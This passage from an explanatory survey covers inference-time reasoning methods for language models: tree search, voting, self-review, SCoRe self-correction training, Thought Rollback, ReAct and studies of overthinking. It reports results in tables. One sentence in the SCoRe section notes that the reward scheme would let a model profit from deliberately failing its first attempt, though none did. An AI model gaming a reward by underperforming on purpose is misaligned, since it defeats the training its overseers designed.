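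The scores were also least reliable early in a solution, when a tree search has to decide which branches to prune. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since a sound beginning can still lead to a wrong answer. Someone choosing among finished chains can wait for the later, more reliable scores.

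This and the work of Yu and colleagues suggest that the proposer's importance in the Game of 24 doesn't carry over to mathematics in general. After one step of the puzzle, the evaluator has only three numbers to assess, while a half-finished proof or calculation can be nearly as hard to judge as to complete.

Results with images are more favourable to search. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought*, used GPT-4o-mini as both proposer and evaluator on ten tasks, and scored each state by how many of five separate verdicts called it correct. They tried a breadth-first search of width four and Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a record of every branch and repeatedly extends the one with the highest value of

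$$\frac{V(s)}{C(s)}+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln C(s_{\text{parent}})}{C(s)}}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total score that state $s$ has collected, $C(s)$ is the number of visits to it, and $w$ is a weight. The first term is larger for branches that have scored well and the second is larger for rarely visited ones, so a low early score does not permanently rule out a branch.

Monte Carlo search beat a vote over five chains on all ten tasks, whether the model reasoned in text alone or also edited the images. The search could run for up to 30 rounds, so it had much more computation available than the vote. When the model reasoned in text alone, breadth-first search did well on most tasks but scored 37.8% on V\* Bench, a test of finding details in images, compared with 46.2% for a single chain and 53.4% for Monte Carlo search. Wrongful pruning would explain that pattern, though Lin and colleagues didn't test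 for it.

Search has had other successes. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) cites REBASE, a tree search with a trained evaluator that outperformed both independent sampling and Monte Carlo search. In *Mitigating Error Propagation in Chain-of-Thought* (Zhu, Wang and Li, 2026), a three-step tree repaired 31 of 50 flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on the first try, six more than an earlier tool that used a single chain. The difference is small, and the new system also changed how it located the faulty code, so the tree may not account for all of the improvement.

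Wei, Zhang and colleagues conclude from their survey that tree search helps most when a program can check the result, as with code and some mathematics. They warn that more search can lower accuracy when the evaluator's scores have little to do with correctness.

### What a wider search cannot repair

Search can replace a bad step, such as 4 + 9, when a good one is available at the same point, but it cannot change how the designer has divided the problem into steps. If each step in a Game of 24 search had to combine a running total with one new number, the search could still solve 4, 9, 10 and 13 through (9 + 10 − 13) × 4. It could not solve 1, 1, 3 and 5 at any width or with any evaluator, because the only solution, (1 + 3) × (1 + 5), requires holding two separate results at once.

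The small tree that Yao and colleagues used for GSM8K is a less artificial case, and it keeps only one of its five strategies. If that strategy is based on a misreading of the question, every solution will be too, and the final vote can only choose among them. Keeping several strategies would help if at least one were based on a correct reading. A reasoning model can instead change its approach partway through a chain if it detects the misreading.

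The evaluator may also share the proposer's mistake, much as chains in a vote can share a wrong answer. In the problem about Jennie's letters, a model that misreads the question as how many letters still need stamps will propose 60 − 20 = 40. When the same model evaluates that step, it will probably approve it, since the arithmetic is correct and fits the misreading.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this bias on questions about medical images. Six models judged incorrect answers from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers and how easy each error is to accept, a model was still more likely to accept an incorrect answer if it had written that answer itself. The test used finished answers, but there is no obvious reason partial solutions would escape the bias.

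*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that using a different model as the evaluator helps. For reasoning models such as DeepSeek and Qwen3, gains were largest when a model from another family checked the solutions, smaller with a different model from the same family, and almost zero with self-checking. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written. Information from outside any model can help even more. In the database experiments, showing GPT-3.5 the program's output raised its accuracy as an evaluator from 67% to 90%, because a crash reveals that a program is wrong even when the code looks plausible.

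## Finding and correcting mistakes while the reasoning runs

Self-consistency works around a mistake by outvoting the chain that contains it, and tree-of-thoughts does so by dropping the branch. A model can also check its own reasoning and correct the mistake. When researchers asked models to do this in 2023, accuracy usually fell. Training has since made correction much more reliable, but models can still replace a correct step with a wrong one.

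### Asking a model to review its answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three successive prompts to have a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again with the review in view. The model received no outside information about whether its first answer was right. The table shows accuracy before any review and after two rounds, on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

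| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |

When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. Its accuracy fell much further on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so checking an answer for problems can easily lead the model to switch to one of them.

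The wording of the review prompt also mattered. For the scores in the table, GPT-4-Turbo was told to report "any serious problems". When it was told only to verify the answer and explain, its accuracy after two rounds was half a percentage point below the starting level on both sets, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. Review did little to help or harm that model's accuracy.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from review because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Much of that gain could come from eliminating wrong options. The questions have five options, so a model that is told its first answer is wrong and picks at random from the other four has an even chance of finding the right one within two more tries. Guessing this way would raise accuracy to 87.9%.

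Another earlier gain from review and revision depended on a weak first prompt. On a writing task with a list of required words, seven calls of review and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more fully in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and review lowered the score to 75.1.

### Locating an error and fixing it

A review can fail because the model misses the mistake or cannot repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains written by Google's PaLM 2 for five kinds of puzzle and marked the first wrong step in each. In one chain, PaLM 2 has to sort the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity alphabetically. It works out that phone comes before ponderosa, but then gives the order as credulity,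 phone, ponderosa, leaving out hypochlorite. The last step restores the word without comment, so the answer is right despite the mistake in the chain.

People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of chains.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake in its own chain. The model resampled that step, with up to eight tries to get one that differed from the original, and then finished the chain with greedy decoding. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table shows how many wrong answers became right. One task, Dyck languages, is to close a sequence of nested brackets in the correct order.

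| Task | Corrected, true location | Corrected, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Dyck languages | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Models told where the mistake was corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as they did with a random restart, so Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Their study's title overstates how well models correct mistakes once given the location, since more than half of the wrong answers still stayed wrong on every task. However, the procedure allowed only one repair per chain, so a chain with a second mistake would still fail.

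Repair also spoiled some right answers, up to 11% of them when the model knew the location. Whether that matters depends on how accurate the model already is. If a review corrects a share $g$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $l$ of the right ones, then a model with accuracy $a$ gains $g(1-a)$ and loses $l\,a$. The review raises accuracy only if

$$a<\frac{g}{g+l}.$$

On the shuffled objects, $g$ was 43.9% and $l$ was 6.7%, which puts the limit at 87%. A model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. A strong model therefore needs a much more careful reviewer than a weak one. The estimate of $l$ is rough because it comes from only 45 chains.

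Correction can help even when the reviewer sometimes gets the location of a mistake wrong. Tyen and colleagues simulated reviewers with different levels of accuracy, and on most tasks the gains outweighed the losses once the reviewer was right 60 to 70% of the time. They also trained a small model to find mistakes, each time using four of the tasks for training and the fifth for testing. It beat a much larger model without this training on four of the five tests, but its best score was 38%, well below the 60 to 70% needed on most tasks.

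Von Recum and colleagues later ran newer models on the same chains. These are some of their scores for finding the first mistake:

| Model | Dyck languages | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 62.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 15.2% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 82.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 38.1% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 50.8% |
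| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 50.7% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.3% |

The progress is real, but smaller than it looks in the table. GPT-4 had to read the whole chain and name the wrong step immediately, whereas o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reasons before it answers. When Tyen and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one step at a time, it reached 44.3% on a sample of the Dyck chains. When it could also write out its reasoning about each step, it reached 90.7% on the shuffled objects, almost the same as o3. But every extra check is another chance of a false alarm, and on logical deduction GPT-4 fell to 10.3%.

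The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the Thinking version is a reasoning model. It did far better on three tasks and about the same on the other two, so reasoning training helps models find some kinds of mistake much more than others. However, PaLM 2 made all these mistakes, and models tend to have more trouble catching their own. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models also struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they were shown a correct solution.

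### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called SCoRe that trains a model on pairs of attempts. The model solves a problem, reads an instruction that there might be an error in its solution, and then writes a second one. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A bonus goes to any improvement, so if $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts, the total is

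$$r_1+r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. With $\alpha=2$, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3, two right attempts earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a right attempt followed by a wrong one costs 1. On this scale a model could profit from failing the first attempt on purpose. In practice it did not, since first attempts became more accurate during training.

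The bonus was added because ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts taught the model to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. An earlier stage of training also discourages this habit by rewarding only the second attempt. A penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's, so the model has to practise improving on them.

Kumar and colleagues compared SCoRe with training that takes less compute, in which the model imitates ready-made examples of correction. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on 500 competition problems from MATH. The last two columns show shares of all 500 problems.

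| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
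| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Review lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers. By the earlier formula, training raised the accuracy below which review is worthwhile from about 24% to 86%, mostly because the model spoiled fewer right answers. In programming, most of the improvement came instead from correcting more wrong answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected 15.2% of all problems on its second attempt, up from 7.9% before training.

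Training on flawed solutions did less because the model learned to correct the mistakes in its training examples, but its own mistakes changed as it learned. This is clearest in the programming results. Training on wrong programs paired with right ones raised the share of another model's faulty programs, a fixed set, that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost level with SCoRe's 60.6%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2. Similarly, the small models that Wu and colleagues trained on chains with planted errors caught that kind of error far more often than their own.

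Reasoning models learn to backtrack without being told to try again. Their training mainly rewards a right final answer, so a chain that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, and training makes both more likely. It is hard to say how much accuracy backtracking adds by itself. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 76.7% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition with its usual reasoning, but 3.3% when they made it answer immediately and took a vote over 64 attempts. That difference includes the other benefits of a long chain as well as backtracking.

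### Procedures that change course

Other researchers left the model's training alone and built the return to an earlier step into the procedure. In *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback*, Chen and Li (2024) describe one that works as follows:

1. After each new step, the model reviews the chain so far and lists any steps that look wrong.
2. If it lists any, the procedure goes back to just before the earliest one. It adds the model's analysis of the error to the prompt, and the model writes a new step from there.
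3. The old line of reasoning continues as well, in case the review was mistaken.
4. When eight solutions are complete, a weighted vote picks the answer. A solution counts for more if its path drew on many error analyses, and for less if the model found many errors in it.

A depth-first tree search backtracks one level at a time and does not record why a branch failed. Thought Rollback can jump straight from the sixth step back to the first, and it gives the model a record of what went wrong. On the Game of 24, more than 80% of first steps generated before any rollback failed, compared with fewer than 30% of those generated after five rollbacks.

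On problems from MATH, the method did much better than tree search and used far more tokens. These are Chen and Li's results with a version of GPT-4:

| Procedure | Problems solved | Tokens written per problem | Tokens read per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 44.7% | 212 | 110 |
| Tree search | 48.0% | 1,570 | 9,964 |
| Thought Rollback with vote | 71.9% | 7,485 | 46,905 |

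Without the vote, Thought Rollback solved 55.0%, so more than half of its 27-point gain over the single chain depended on combining several solutions. The method also relies on the model's ability to judge its own steps. Llama 2 70B answered 65.4% of a set of academic questions correctly in a single call, but 58.3% with Thought Rollback, which took 22 calls. Chen and Li acknowledge that mistaken reviews cause many rollbacks, so the procedure keeps the old paths.

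Reviewing its own chain of thought gives a model no new facts. Yao et al. (2022) point out in *ReAct* that a model using only a chain of thought has no way to update its knowledge. Their method lets the model alternate between reasoning and actions, such as searching Wikipedia, and adds each result to the text before the model continues. If a chain assumes the wrong birthplace for someone, for example, a search can contradict it before later steps build on it.

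*ReAct* (Yao, 2023) reports that such searches reduced invented facts and the spread of errors in question answering. ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and 10 points higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop, than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. However, these gains may not come from interleaving reasoning with actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts on ALFWorld and found that performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, lowered performance. Stechly and colleagues found a similar dependence for chain-of-thought prompts in Blocksworld.

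*ADaPT* (2023) changes the size of a step during a task, which tree of thoughts cannot do. The model first tries the whole task. If it fails, the procedure splits the task into smaller ones and handles each the same way. For example, a model that fails at "put a clean mug on the desk" might next try finding a mug, washing it and carrying it to the desk as separate tasks, and split only the one that fails. Success rates rose by up to 28.3 points on ALFWorld, 27 on WebShop and 33 on a crafting game. ADaPT needs a reliable sign that an attempt has failed, which is easier to get in a game than in a word problem.

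A worked example can also teach a model to change course within a single chain. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, started from prompts that show a complete search, including dead ends and returns to earlier states. On the Game of 24, a model with such a prompt solved 71% of the puzzles in one query, compared with 69% for tree of thoughts. The choices in the example searches did not need to be sensible, since the model still solved 70% when Sel and colleagues spliced together random pieces of four failed attempts and one successful attempt, always ending with the successful one. The model seems to have learned from the examples that it could abandon a line of reasoning, rather than which line to prefer.

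In long searches of this kind, the model also lost track of the current state. Sel and colleagues therefore had it write out the state at intervals, much as Serval's reminders of the true count kept a model from continuing with a wrong count.

### Revision against more attempts at the same cost

Every revision uses tokens that could have paid for another independent attempt. The few comparisons at similar cost give mixed results.

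Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers to GSM8K questions and revised their own. After two rounds, or nine responses in total, the debate scored 83.0%, while a plain vote over nine independent chains scored 88.2%. After one round, or six responses, the debate scored 83.2%, compared with 85.3% for a vote over six chains. Copies that read each other's answers are no longer independent, so a persuasive mistake by one can spread to the others.

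A model trained to revise showed the opposite result. With 32 solutions per problem, Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe model gained 7.4 points from voting over 32 independent attempts and 10.5 points from 16 attempts followed by one revision each. The results probably differ because of the training, although the two studies also used different tasks and forms of revision.

Thought Rollback is harder to judge because it used about 35 times as many tokens on MATH as a single chain, so a fair comparison would be with a vote over about 35 chains. On GSM8K, using GPT-3.5 and five worked examples, Thought Rollback scored 87.8% and a vote over 15 chains scored 87.4%. On the Game of 24, it solved 87% of the puzzles with about 6,000 tokens each, while the original tree search solved 74% with 5,500, but the two experiments used different versions of GPT-4. When Chen and Li ran their own tree search, it solved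 only 25.6% with half as many tokens, so their implementation was probably weaker than the original.

The published gains for ReAct and ADaPT are in success rates, without controlling for the amount of computation used. Comparing them with voting also makes less sense, because voting over a hundred chains cannot supply a fact that all of them lack.

### When revision goes wrong

Reasoning models constantly revise their reasoning, but the revisions don't always improve it. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this process step by step in the chains of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, as it worked on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the Game of 24, and planning a series of actions. A language model labelled each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis or rejecting one. A program then rebuilt the state of the reasoning as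 a tree. Because the puzzles have checkable solutions, the program could also determine whether a rejected hypothesis would still have worked.

The puzzle 4, 9, 10 and 13 from the discussion of tree search can illustrate the failures. One solution starts with 13 − 9 = 4, while starting with 4 + 9 = 13 does not lead to one. The wasted share in the table is the median share of a chain's tokens spent on the stretch of reasoning that a failure starts. The odds ratio compares chains that contain the failure with chains of the same length on the same task that do not, and a value above 1 means a wrong answer was more likely with the failure.

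| Failure | Illustration | Wasted share | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming a rejected hypothesis | Ruling out 4 + 9, then continuing from it later | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Rejecting a hypothesis that works | Deciding that 13 − 9 cannot lead to 24 | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Abandoning a hypothesis that works | Leaving 13 − 9 half explored | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Deriving something that does not follow | Using the 10 twice | 2.6% | 2.90 |
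| Leaving a complete, correct solution | Finding (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), then trying something else | 0.7% | 0.08 |

Resuming a rejected hypothesis was usually pointless, because most rejected hypotheses were dead ends. Doing so did little harm each time, but chains that did it were more likely to run out of tokens (odds ratio 1.42). Rejecting a good hypothesis did far more harm, because the model rarely returned to one it had rejected. It returned to hypotheses it had abandoned without rejecting in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task.

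Invalid steps harmed the answers most, and the model caught fewer than a third of them when it checked its own work. When it checked the same result again, it changed its verdict less than 5% of the time. The model also rarely returned to a complete, correct solution after leaving it. The odds ratio in the last row is nevertheless very low, because most of these departures happened in chains that still ended in a right answer. Among the chains that failed, between a sixth and a third contained a complete, correct solution.

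Four researchers checked samples of these labels by hand. They confirmed 77% of the cases where the model left a correct solution and 78% of the invalid deductions, but only 32% of the abandoned hypotheses and subgoals, so the estimates for these are much less certain. The main results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters, but they suggest that a chain's wording is a poor guide to its quality. Half of the steps flagged as premature changes of direction because of words such as "alternatively" were leaving a line of reasoning that was already a dead end. Training a model to use such words less would therefore discourage good decisions about as often as bad ones.

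Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied how often models reach a right answer and then lose it. They cut each chain after every line, made the model answer at that point, and noted when the answer first became right. If the finished chain then ended in a wrong answer, they counted it as harmful overthinking. This happened to a Qwen3 model on 22.1% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and 33.3% of the problems in the 2025 AIME. If every chain had stopped at its first right answer, the model would have scored 77.9% on GPQA instead of 55.8%, and 91.7% on the AIME instead of 58.3%.

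Nobody could achieve those scores in practice, because finding the first right answer requires the answer key. The scores also include lucky guesses. The GPQA chains averaged 125 lines, so the model had about that many chances to guess the right one of four options. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck explained the effect, it should be stronger on multiple-choice questions. In their tests with images, it was weaker on those questions, at 11% of solved questions compared with 24% when the model had to write its own answer. Their argument is reasonable, though the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

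The ARBOR results give a stricter measure of the problem because they count only solutions that the model had written out in full. By that measure, a sixth to a third of failed chains had contained the right answer, compared with half of Qwen3's failures on GPQA and four fifths of those on the AIME by Caldarella and colleagues' measure. The tasks differ, but the higher figures probably include many answers that the model would not have settled on by itself.

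Stopping early does not solve the problem of models losing right answers. Caldarella and colleagues made a model answer after each line of its reasoning and ended the chain once the answer had stayed the same for five lines in a row. In their tests with images, this cut the average length from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of questions on which the model lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some chains now stopped after leaving the right answer and before they would have returned to it. Another model examined 4,842 chains that had lost a right answer, comparing the last point where each was right with its ending. The cause was usually a misread image or a conclusion that did not follow, and rarely an arithmetic slip.

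Dang and colleagues offer one reason why models keep reasoning after they have the answer. They argue that a model forms a quick guess as soon as it reads a question, and checks more when its reasoned answer conflicts with that guess. To measure the guess, they had the model answer 64 times without reasoning. When the guesses were further from the final answer, chains were 21 to 43% longer in the main tests. The reasoning up to the first answer was about as long whether the guesses were close to the final answer or far from it, which suggests that harder questions did not cause the extra length.

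In a more direct test, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation reached its first answer. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31 to 53%, and accuracy hardly changed. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem. The result fits their explanation, but deleting the question also removes the text a model would need to reread to notice that it had misunderstood something or left something out, such as the edges that DeepSeek-R1 overlooked in graph problems.

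### Does "think step by step" still help?

*To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompting has large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

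Reasoning models already write a chain of thought before they answer, so asking them to reason step by step adds even less. Meincke and colleagues tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, with 25 runs per question for each prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models, and lowered it for another reasoning model. A gain of about 3% doesn't justify taking 20 to 80% more time in most uses, although it might where accuracy matters far more than speed.

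Those tests date from June 2025, several generations of models ago, and they cover one set of science questions. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (acdigest, 2026) lists the phrase among the techniques that have stopped working, but its figures are still those of Meincke and colleagues. Newer models may gain even less from the phrase, since their training has continued to reward unprompted reasoning. The phrase may also still help when a model is set to think only briefly, which an average over default settings would not show.
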